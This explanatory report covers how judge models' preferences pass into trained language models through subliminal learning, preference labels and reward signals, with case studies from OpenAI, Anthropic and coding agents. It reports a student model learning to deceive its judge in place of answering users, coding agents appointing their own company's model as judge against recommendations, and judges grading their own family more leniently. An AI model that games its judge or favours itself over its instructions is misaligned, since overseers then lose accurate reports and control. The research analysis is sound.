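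The closest parallel in trained models is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models situations where honesty conflicts with kindness, such as telling someone what you thought of a cake that deserved one star out of five. They used each model's choice of replies to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be either. They followed Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B through training on two preference datasets, once by direct preference optimization and once by reinforcement learning with a reward model.

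The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the differences between Qwen and Llama narrowed little after that. Qwen continued to put more weight on information, whichever dataset the researchers used. The reward model experiments followed a similar course, but this result is not evidence that a reward model passed on its base's values, because both models in the reinforcement learning runs had the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. The remaining differences must therefore have come from the trained models' own starting points.

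On one measure, though, the shared reward model may have made the models more alike. Murthy and colleagues estimated the balance between honesty and kindness that a model tries to project. With reinforcement learning, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7, where 1 is entirely informative. With direct preference optimization, which uses no reward model, Qwen ended close to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. Testing whether ArmoRM's Llama base contributed to this would have required a second reward model with the same training data and a different base.

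## Training experiments on what passes from judge to trained model

Two studies from 2026 trained the same model under judges that differed only in one bias. To rule out other ways for the judge to influence the model, the model never saw text from the judge, and the text it wrote for judging had no visible connection with the bias. Both studies build on an earlier experiment in which a model passed on a preference through its writing.

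### Subliminal learning and the dispute over LoRA

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell a model that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before. They called this transfer subliminal learning. They also gave a mathematical argument that training a student model on a teacher model's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started with the same weights, and they found no transfer between models that started with different weights.

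Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Mentions of other animals peaked at other ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, since removing the prompt used in training reduced the rate at rank 32 from 50.4% to 12.9%.

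Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer doesn't require LoRA. In Pythia-160M, a preference passed to the student even when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent. Both results may be right, since Nief and colleagues studied chat models with billions of weights, while Pythia-160M is a small open model with 160 million weights and no post-training. Together, the results suggest that transfer depends heavily on settings a developer would choose for unrelated reasons.

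Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models that started with different weights, though it was much weaker. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and measured how much stronger it was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
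| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. NVIDIA used a similar method to train Nemotron 3.5 Super on its alignment teacher. In the experiments, preferences passed to the student in fewer steps than with number sequences. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison of probabilities, transfer fell sharply but not to zero. Most of the preference had therefore passed through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, although the text mentioned no animals. A judge that returns a single score doesn't supply these probabilities, so it can't pass on preferences this way.

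### Preference labels from a judge that loves cats

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a preference can pass when the judge only picks which answers are better. They used Qwen2.5-7B as both judge and student. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge then measured how likely each continuation was under two system prompts, one saying that it loved the target animal and one neutral:

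score = log(probability with the animal prompt) − log(probability with the neutral prompt)

A continuation that was twice as likely with the animal prompt would score 0.69. The researchers labeled the highest-scoring continuation "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". They then trained the student either to imitate 10,000 chosen continuations or, using direct preference optimization (DPO), to prefer the chosen continuation in each of 30,000 pairs.

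They also trained a model on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carry a preference, swapping them should reverse it, whereas a side effect of training on numbers should appear with either set of labels. They trained a control model on pairs that a neutral judge had chosen. They then asked each model to pick its favourite of five animals in 50 differently worded questions. The table shows how each model's preference for the target animal differed from the control's, apparently in percentage points, with normal labels first and swapped labels second.

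| Animal | Imitation | DPO | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 / −0.32 | +5.47 / −7.87 | +2.13 / −4.44 |
| Lion | +1.98 / −0.28 | +9.51 / −3.73 | +8.01 / −4.12 |
| Panda | +1.04 / −0.31 | +0.29 / −1.07 | +4.47 / −0.01 |

Normal labels raised the preference in all nine cases and swapped labels lowered it in all nine, which is good evidence that the labels carried the preference. The sizes of these changes are less certain, because Magistrali and colleagues' error estimates reflect variation among the 50 questions, not among repeated training runs.

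In a second round, the trained students wrote new continuations, which the researchers judged and used for training in the same way. With imitation, the gap between normal and swapped labels grew for all three animals, for example from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, it shrank for all three, for example from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions and from 1.36 to 0.18 for pandas. The paper's abstract mentions only the growth. The trained students never took over the judging, so the second round shows the effect of putting a model through the same kind of judging twice, not whether a preference persists along a line of judges.

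These judges also never gave a verdict in words. In a smaller experiment with DPO, the judge read two continuations and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". On all 50 questions, the student trained on the cat-loving judge's normal labels preferred cats less than the student trained on swapped labels. The difference usually went the wrong way for lions and pandas too. Judges that the researchers had first trained to love the animal did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. Most developers use judges that write a verdict, so this weaker result is closer to practice than the results in the table.

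### The same test with ordinary reinforcement learning

Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the neutral score to isolate the animal's effect on the judgment. A real judge's score also includes everything else the judge responds to. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) therefore used the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO, the training method from the headache example.

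Kim and Choi trained two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, for 80 steps. A student wrote lists of invented words, or of numbers such as 0.37, in groups of eight. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, and Kim and Choi gave it a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. They blocked the animals' names. The reward for a list was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to it.

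A student's preferences can drift during training for reasons unrelated to the judge, so the researchers paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal. They measured a student's preference by comparing the log-probabilities it gave to the two animals' names in 40 fixed sentences. They defined transfer as half the difference between the two students' changes in preference.

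The experiment covered 48 combinations of two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers dropped two combinations because the untrained student broke the rules for lists too often, and repeated each of the other 46 with 8 to 28 pairs of twins. They found transfer in 17 combinations at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that we would expect about one in twenty such findings to be false. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold. All 18 effects were in the judge's direction, including six in which the student wrote only numbers.

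To check the cause, Kim and Choi scored every list with both twins' judges and used the average as the reward. This removed only the difference between the judges. In the two combinations they tested, transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, and neither of the new values was distinguishable from zero. In other ways, the students changed as much as before.

### How scores for numbers can change a preference for animals

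Every output of a model depends on the same weights, so making one list more likely slightly changes the probability of everything else, including the names of animals. Let *k* be the effect of making a particular list more likely on a student's preference for elephants over tigers. For a small update, Kim and Choi's "first-order" account is

change in preference ≈ learning rate × sum over all lists of (advantage × *k*)

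Here is an invented example with four lists, leaving out the learning rate and the division by the standard deviation.

| List | Advantage from elephant judge | Advantage from tiger judge | Half the difference | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.1 | −2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |

Multiplying each advantage by *k* and adding the results gives −1.4 for the elephant judge's student and −2.6 for the tiger judge's. Both students move towards tigers, mainly because both judges rate list 1 highly. But the elephant judge's student moves less, and the transfer is half the difference, or +0.6. A different student would have different values of *k*. If they were +2, −1, +3 and 0, the same two judges would produce a transfer of −0.6, and the elephant judge's student would end up with a weaker preference for elephants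 than the tiger judge's student.

In the real runs, students often moved in the same direction under both judges. In one combination, Llama students moved towards lemurs by 0.59 under a sloth judge and by 0.77 under a lemur judge. The study always measures transfer relative to the twin, so this counts as a transfer of +0.089, even though the sloth judge's students ended up liking sloths less than they had at the start. What the two judges had in common usually affected the students far more than the judges' favourite animals did.

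### Four stages at which transfer can fail

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages. The first is *emission*, in which the judge's scores for the lists depend on its animal. This happened in 45 of the 46 combinations. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the animal determined how strongly the judge preferred larger ones, but this was unrelated to the animal's real size.

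The effect on the judge's scores depended more on which animal its prompt named than on its attitude to that animal. "You hate otters" changed the scores in much the same way as "You love otters". In three of six combinations, students of a judge that hated an animal still shifted towards that animal. When the prompts instead mentioned two animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, the effect on the scores fell to a fifth or less, and transfer was no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuned judges with matched wording also produced no transfer towards the judge's preference. Much of what passed to the students was therefore probably an association with a word rather than the judge's preference.

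The second stage, *absorption*, concerns whether the judge favours lists with a positive *k* for this student. Kim and Choi measure it as the correlation between *k* and half the difference in advantages. It can vary a great deal between judges with the same stated preference. Two judges that preferred elephants, fine-tuned in the same way but with different random seeds, had absorption of −0.41 and +0.42. Their students had transfer of −0.093 and +0.092.

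In the third stage, which they call *transfer*, these small pushes have to accumulate over 80 steps. The student's writing and *k* both change during training. When the researchers recalculated *k* along the way, the formula gave the right direction of change in 59 of 60 intervals. Measurements from before training were much less useful. The combination with the highest absorption showed almost no transfer. Using absorption to predict which combinations would show established transfer was right 57% of the time, while always predicting "none" would have been right 61% of the time.

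In the last stage, *behaviour*, the shift has to reach what the student says, which it rarely did. Transfer averaged 0.035 across the 18 combinations, so the twins' log-odds differed by 0.07 on average. If one twin gave both animals equal probability, the other would give its judge's favourite about 51.7%. Kim and Choi sampled answers from students in twelve combinations and found possible changes in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither remained significant after they corrected for testing all twelve.

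A larger shift didn't necessarily change the answers more. Transfer in the sloth and lemur combination described above was about three times as large as in a similar one with warblers and slugs, but only the warbler and slug combination showed a possible change in sampled answers. A direct answer usually begins with a capitalized singular such as "Warbler", and the shift had made that form more likely for warblers but not for sloths.

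### Judges from the same family and from other families

The judge in these runs began as an exact copy of the student. Kim and Choi also tested whether transfer would occur with a judge that was only related to the student. They took eight combinations where transfer was already established and replaced the judge with a model of about 8 billion weights.

| Judge | Mean transfer |
|---|---|
| Student's own starting model | +0.041 |
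| Larger model from the same family | −0.007 |
| Larger model from the other family | +0.012 |

The first figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose these combinations after they had already shown transfer, and luck would have contributed to some of those results. Their comparison across all 46 combinations avoids this problem. When the judges were similar in size to the student but came from the other family, mean transfer fell from 0.016 to 0.002, and no combination met the criterion.

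The replacement judges' scores still depended on their favourite animal and still changed the students, but these judges favoured different lists from the original judge. On the same lists, the animal's effect on a replacement judge's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with its effect on the original judge's scores. A shared family name is therefore not enough for this kind of transfer. The judge and student have to be similar enough that the same lists are connected with the same animal in both.

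Two of the judges developers have described come close to this condition. DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers to some tasks, and NVIDIA built the judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra from Ultra's own weights, but neither judge is known to use the probability of a text as its score. Kim and Choi didn't test an intermediate case, in which a successor starts from its predecessor's weights and then goes through extensive further training. The distillation results from Tang and colleagues suggest that some compatibility could survive that training, since a common starting point gave a median increase of 6.0 points even when the order of training data differed.

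### Judges that like rude or harsh answers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with dispositions that a developer would not want. They told one judge in its prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told its counterpart that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only numbers or invented words. Kim and Choi tested twelve combinations, each with 40 pairs of twins.

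At the end of training, six combinations showed established transfer, but in two of them the students moved away from the judge's preference. Qwen students that wrote numbers for a judge that favored rudeness described themselves as more polite than their twins did. The strongest result in the judge's direction came from Qwen students that wrote invented words for a harsh judge. Its effect size of 0.95 is the average effect divided by the variation between runs, so it measures how consistent the effect was rather than how large. The choices implied by the students' probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

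These judges' prompts differed by one adjective, just as most of the animal prompts differed by one noun. The control with matched wording covered only animals, so the effect here may have come more from the word "harsh" than from the judge's approval of harshness. The result still matters for safety because no filter on the training text would catch the effect. Kim and Choi suggest testing a judge's scores for a list of named dispositions before training. That could identify some unsuitable judges, but the reversals and the poor predictions for animals show that passing the test would guarantee little.

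### When the judge changes with the model

In a self-rewarding loop, a model judges its own answers, trains on the judgments, and then judges the next round with its new weights. Kim and Choi's judge stayed fixed, but their runs show a preference for familiar text that also operates in such a loop. Apart from the effect of the animal, the judge's score for a list had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the probability that the student's starting model gave to that list. Training therefore rewarded lists that were typical of the student, and its lists became less varied. This preference changed the students far more than any animal did.

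The toy model of a lineage shows why it matters whether the judge is updated. If the reward is the judge's log-probability, the difference in reward between two answers equals the judge's log-odds, so *a* equals 1. With starting log-odds of 0.2, β of 0.5, and every round continuing from the last round's weights, a fixed judge adds 0.1 each round. After ten rounds the log-odds are 1.2, which gives the favoured answer a 77% share. Updating the judge each round instead gives the earlier table's case of continued weights at full weight, where the share passed 99.9%.

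Real self-rewarding systems don't necessarily behave like this. When a model judges an answer, it may use standards that have little to do with how likely it was to write that answer. Training the model as a judge, as DeepSeek does, could also keep its standards stable if that training includes external labels. To measure the effect of updating the judge, researchers would have to run the loop twice from the same starting point, once with the judge updating and once with a frozen copy.

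### Judges of ordinary answers

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained student models to respond to ordinary requests. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some learned to output only a score. Others first learned to imitate the large judge's written reasoning, then practised predicting its scores by reinforcement learning. Each small judge provided the reward for training a Llama 3.1, a Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3 model with GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers.

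All the models trained with judges that gave only a score ended up reward hacking. Their own judges eventually gave most of them the maximum score, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, nor did a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request.

Students of reasoning judges got higher and higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but a Llama student did so by learning to deceive the judge. In all of the roughly 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected, it wrote text designed to convince a judge that its response was correct, instead of doing what the user asked. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this student's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public benchmark. The student has 8 billion weights, yet it scored higher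 than Gemini 2.5 on this measure.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict these results. Qwen3-4B judges that had learned from the large judge's reasoning scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement, and those trained only on its scores reached 85.1. Yet students of the second kind of judge earned low scores from gpt-oss-120b, as did students of judges without reasoning. One explanation is that a small judge that imitates the large judge's reasoning also acquires its blind spots. If so, a weakness passed from an OpenAI model to a Qwen judge, and a Llama student learned to exploit it.

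The experiment can't show how general the weakness is. GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges may have been fooled for a reason specific to that company's models. The Qwen students did worse on the public benchmark than the Llama student. The small judges were also all Qwen3 models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a judge's family from that of its training.

### Why the results differ

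Kim and Choi's formula helps to explain why changing the judge removed transfer in their experiment but need not do so with ordinary text. A liking for elephants can pass through lists of numbers only if the student happens to connect certain numbers with elephants. A liking for a reassuring phrase doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because making answers with the phrase more likely makes the phrase more likely in any student, so *k* is positive from the start. A judge from an unrelated family can therefore pass on a visible habit if the student sometimes produces it. The DPO version of the preference leakage experiment fits this explanation, since GPT-4o and Gemini had a small but measurable effect on a Mistral model just by choosing among its answers.

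The task also limits what a judge can influence. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, trained a model to solve visual problems in short, structured steps. A correct final answer received the full main reward. A large Qwen3 judge compared the steps with a reference solution to give wrong answers partial credit, and its counts of useful steps also fed into a bonus. Because so much of the reward depended on the answer key, a different judge would probably change accuracy very little. But accuracy is a poor measure of inherited preferences, because the trained model could solve as many problems as before and still have picked up its judge's tone or preference for a particular animal.

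The length of training may matter as much as the choice of judge. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, use of the deceptive strategy rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so an 80-step experiment would have missed it. Subliminal transfer may instead fade with longer training. When Kim and Choi extended one combination to 160 steps without reducing the learning rate, transfer peaked at 0.100 near step 48, then fell to 0.018 by the end.

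## What developers have reported about released models

Most of the training experiments used small models and short runs. Developers have records of much larger runs but rarely publish them. OpenAI did so in April 2026, when it explained why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

### A reward for playfulness

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the company and its users noticed a bigger increase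 with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, and its system prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

The prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of this, but not why mentions of goblins became more common with each release. OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning runs, using its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. This is the right test because training responds to differences between answers to the same prompt. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended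 to score outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if "goblin" went from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and started out 78 times rarer in other answers, it would have gone from about 0.013% to 0.04% of those, which few users would notice. But tripling the rate of a rare word adds about the same amount to its log-odds however rare it was to begin with. On that scale, the reward shifted the model's preference about as far in conversations where it didn't apply as in those where it did.

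This fits Kim and Choi's explanation of transfer. Here, though, the rewarded outputs contained the word that spread, so it could spread without a coincidental link like the one between number lists and elephants.

### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained creature words, and the model began to use those words more often. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of texts, and this strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

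OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The last two steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the habit back.

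The case is good evidence that an accidental preference in a reward can survive into a later model. OpenAI doesn't say what computed the reward, though, so the case doesn't show that a predecessor acted as judge. A program can't easily measure how playful an answer is, so a language model probably scored the answers, either by following a rubric or as a trained reward model. That model could have been an earlier GPT, a version of the model in training, or a separate model built for the purpose.

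We also can't tell which route contributed most to GPT-5.5's habit of using creature words such as "goblin". GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit by imitation, because its fine-tuning data contained creature words. But its training also began before OpenAI had identified the faulty reward, so the same reward may have acted on it directly. If GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights, it could have had the habit from the outset. OpenAI hasn't reported a training run that removed only one of these influences, so we can't tell from this case whether changing the judge would have been enough to prevent the habit.

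Even if a judge was involved, the rise in goblin mentions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 could have come from an unchanging reward and the reuse of old outputs, without the judge's preference for goblins growing stronger.

### Anthropic's tests of stated authorship

Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models favour one another when they act as judges, and it publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. It often has Claude models review records of other Claude models' behaviour, so a lenient judge could hide a safety problem.

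In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test in which a weaker model carried out simulated tasks as an agent. In some transcripts it did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The model under test scored how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale. Its prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model. The bias is the difference between the average scores under the two labels.

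Both labels were made up. All the transcripts came from a model in the class of Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line, that was not itself being tested. Anthropic chose it so that the results wouldn't depend on whether a judge could recognize its own work.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later version of the test, which used only transcripts with unacceptable behaviour. The table combines the results from the two cards.

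| Judge | Extra leniency when told that Claude was the author |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test, but less than for Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically different from zero |
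| Claude Opus 4.7 | Present |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, so the bias has come and gone between releases rather than growing steadily. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about inheritance unless we know which of these models helped train which.

A tenth of a point would rarely change the outcome of a safety review. It would probably matter even less in training, because a bonus added to every answer in a group cancels out. The bonus could matter when the judge compares Claude's answers with another company's, but a developer can prevent that by not telling the judge who wrote each answer.

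### What a change of label can miss

The style is still visible when the names are hidden, and a test that changes only the label can't detect a preference for familiar text. Suppose two transcripts each deserve 5 points, but the judge gives one an extra 0.8 for its familiar style and another 0.1 for the label "Claude". Changing that label would shift the score by only 0.1.

| Transcript | Judge is told Claude wrote it | Judge is told another model wrote it |
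|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Unfamiliar style | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Anthropic's test compares the two scores within a row and finds a bias of 0.1. Detecting the larger bias requires comparing the rows, using transcripts that differ in style but deserve the same score. Using transcripts from a Haiku-class model doesn't help detect it. They may well be familiar to every Claude judge, but they are equally familiar under both labels, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect.

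This limits how far the test can support other results in the same card. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 score how well several models, including Mythos Preview, followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Opus 4.6 scored the models on 15 dimensions, each from −3 to +3, with about 1,000 results per model. Anthropic warns that the scores may inherit Opus 4.6's biases, and that a model could score well simply by reasoning the same way as its grader. The company doesn't expect this to have had a large effect, and cites the self-preference test in the card for Opus 4.6.

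But the test of labels doesn't address the warning about similar reasoning, because a judge could ignore the label completely and still give higher marks to a model that reasons as it does. Ruling that out would require comparing the judge's marks with those given by other companies' judges, or by people, on the same transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz raises the broader question of how anyone can trust the evaluations if Claude is always the one evaluating Claude.

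A judge may also guess the purpose of the test, because it is unusual to be told that Claude wrote a transcript full of misconduct and then be asked to grade it. In the later card, Anthropic describes signs in Mythos 5.1's internal activity that it sometimes treats a conversation as a test without saying so. A model that suspected a test of favouritism might grade more strictly than usual, though Anthropic doesn't report any sign of this in the self-preference test.

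### Coding agents that appoint the judge

Outside researchers ran a similar test on code. *The Quiet Bundling* (2026) covers about 3,600 decisions by two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. The project began with a class exercise in which Claude Code built a "council" of models from five companies and always made Claude the chairman.

In the first study, Claude and Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. The researchers randomly attributed each piece to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. They found no meaningful favouritism. Claude gave code about the same grade whether it was labelled Claude or Codex, and Codex graded code labelled Codex only slightly higher than code labelled Claude. Both agents gave somewhat higher grades to code labelled as human-written.

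Despite the apparent conflict, this result may be compatible with the finding by Pombal and colleagues that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed code far more often than other models' failed code. Pombal and colleagues varied the code's actual author, while *The Quiet Bundling* varied only the stated author. A judge could ignore the stated author and still overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

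The agents did favour their own companies when they chose which model to use. In the second study, they had to add an AI feature to 25 programs by writing code that called a company's models. Given a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's models more than 80% of the time and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then supplied invented figures showing that the rival's service was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched to the rival, but Claude still used Anthropic's models 88% of the time.

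The third study is the most relevant to lineages. Two agents, Codex and Claude, had to design 30 evaluation systems for subjects such as clinical trials, patents and AI safety, and choose which models would act as judges. When the prompt listed no candidates, both agents almost always chose their own model. When it recommended the main rival, Codex followed the advice, but Claude still chose itself 92% of the time.

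Most of Claude's preference came from the software around the model. Claude Code has its own system prompt and a list of "skills", one of which concerns Anthropic's API, and Claude cited that skill when it explained why it was ignoring the figures that favoured OpenAI. When the researchers ran the same Opus 4.6 model without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's service 16% of the time, down from 88% in the same condition. It appointed itself judge against the prompt's recommendation 7% of the time, down from 92%.

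None of these systems trained a model. But developers also use coding agents to build training pipelines, and an agent with this habit could make a company's own model the judge without anyone considering the alternatives. Developers could easily prevent this by naming the judge in their instructions. The results also show that a preference can persist across generations even if training doesn't transmit it, as long as each new model runs inside the same software with the same prompt.

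### What developers disclose about training judges

How much outsiders can learn about the judges used in training depends heavily on the developer. The reports on Nemotron, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 identify some of these judges, so a reader can trace at least part of the lineage from judge to trained model.

The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the same information. OpenAI explains what the goblin reward was for, what it favored and where the resulting text ended up, which is more than developers usually reveal about a single reward. But it doesn't say what computed the scores, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a predecessor model's preferences were involved.

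Anthropic states that the training data for Mythos 5.1 included text generated by "other models", without naming them. It says in its summary of post-training that the aim was an assistant with the values in the constitution, and doesn't mention a judge there. Crowd workers supply some of Anthropic's preference data by choosing between answers, but the card doesn't give their share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between this part of the November 2026 card and earlier versions. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

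Anthropic is much more open about the judges in its evaluations than about those in its training. It names Opus 4.6 as the scorer for the constitution, Sonnet 4.6 as the model that checked whether Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed on tests, and Opus 4.8 as the monitor that looked for hidden misbehaviour in Mythos 5.1. Readers can therefore allow for a possible family bias in those results, but not in the training, where a biased judge would affect the model itself as well as its reported scores.

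Without the names of the training judges, outsiders can't tell whether successive models had the same judge, or whether a new judge descended from an old one. To measure a judge's influence, they would also need to know how much of the reward came from the judge and how much from answer keys or people, and to have the judge's scores for different answers to the same prompt. Users noticed the goblins on their own, but only OpenAI had the scores that connected them to the Nerdy reward.

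## What studies of human raters show about drift, anchoring and recalibration

When a developer changes judges, a new model may score higher because its answers are better or because the new judge is more generous. Testing organisations have had this problem for decades, because the raters who mark essays and other written answers change from year to year, but a score still has to mean the same thing. Their methods for separating changes in the answers from changes in the raters also suit automated judges, and researchers have begun to use them on language models.

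### Severity, halo and drift

Severity is how low a rater scores, on average, compared with other raters or a reference. Researchers usually estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model, which Uto (2022) sets out in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. The model predicts how likely a rater is to give a response a certain score instead of the score just below it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the formula is

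log(probability of score *k* ÷ probability of score *k* − 1) = quality − severity − task difficulty − threshold for *k*

Quality refers to either the quality of the response or the ability of the person who wrote it. The threshold is the extra difficulty of getting from score *k* − 1 to score *k*.

Suppose two raters score three essays on the same task from 1 to 4. The task difficulty is 0, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3 and 4 are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The lenient rater has a severity of −0.5 and the severe rater +0.5. For an essay of quality 1, the lenient rater's log-odds of giving a 3 instead of a 2 are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. The severe rater's log-odds are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Repeating this for every score gives the averages in the table.

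| Essay | Quality | Average score from the lenient rater | Average score from the severe rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.34 | 2.80 |
| B | 0 | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| C | −1 | 2.20 | 1.66 |

Both raters rank the essays in the same order, but essay B scores as well with the lenient rater as essay A does with the severe one. If each essay had only one rater, B could easily score higher than A. The model can correct for this if both raters have scored some of the same essays, because the raters' log-odds differ by 1 on every essay.

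This correction would hardly matter in GRPO, where a judge's general harshness or leniency cancels out. It matters more when a score must reach a fixed threshold, such as the 75 out of 100 that Gemma 4's translations needed to enter NVIDIA's training data, or when a developer compares scores from two judges.

Halo is an error in which a rater's impression of one thing influences the score for another. Crooked Timber's *Evaluating students* (2012) discusses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of noticing it in his own exam marking. He had been reading each student's answers one after the other, and a good first answer made him more generous about the second. He switched to marking everyone's first answer before anyone's second. A reader of the blog pointed out a drawback of this method. Students who expect the marker to read their answers in order may explain a point fully in the first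 and only briefly in the second.

With a rubric, halo might mean that a fluent style raises the mark for accuracy. The formula above cannot represent this, because it keeps each rater's severity constant across responses. Unlike severity, halo wouldn't cancel out in training.

Rater drift is change over time in how a rater applies the same scoring criteria. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) used the term only for gradual change within a scoring session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability". A language model with fixed weights doesn't get tired, so a developer replacing one version of a judge with another mainly has to worry about differences between sessions.

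### How much human raters drift

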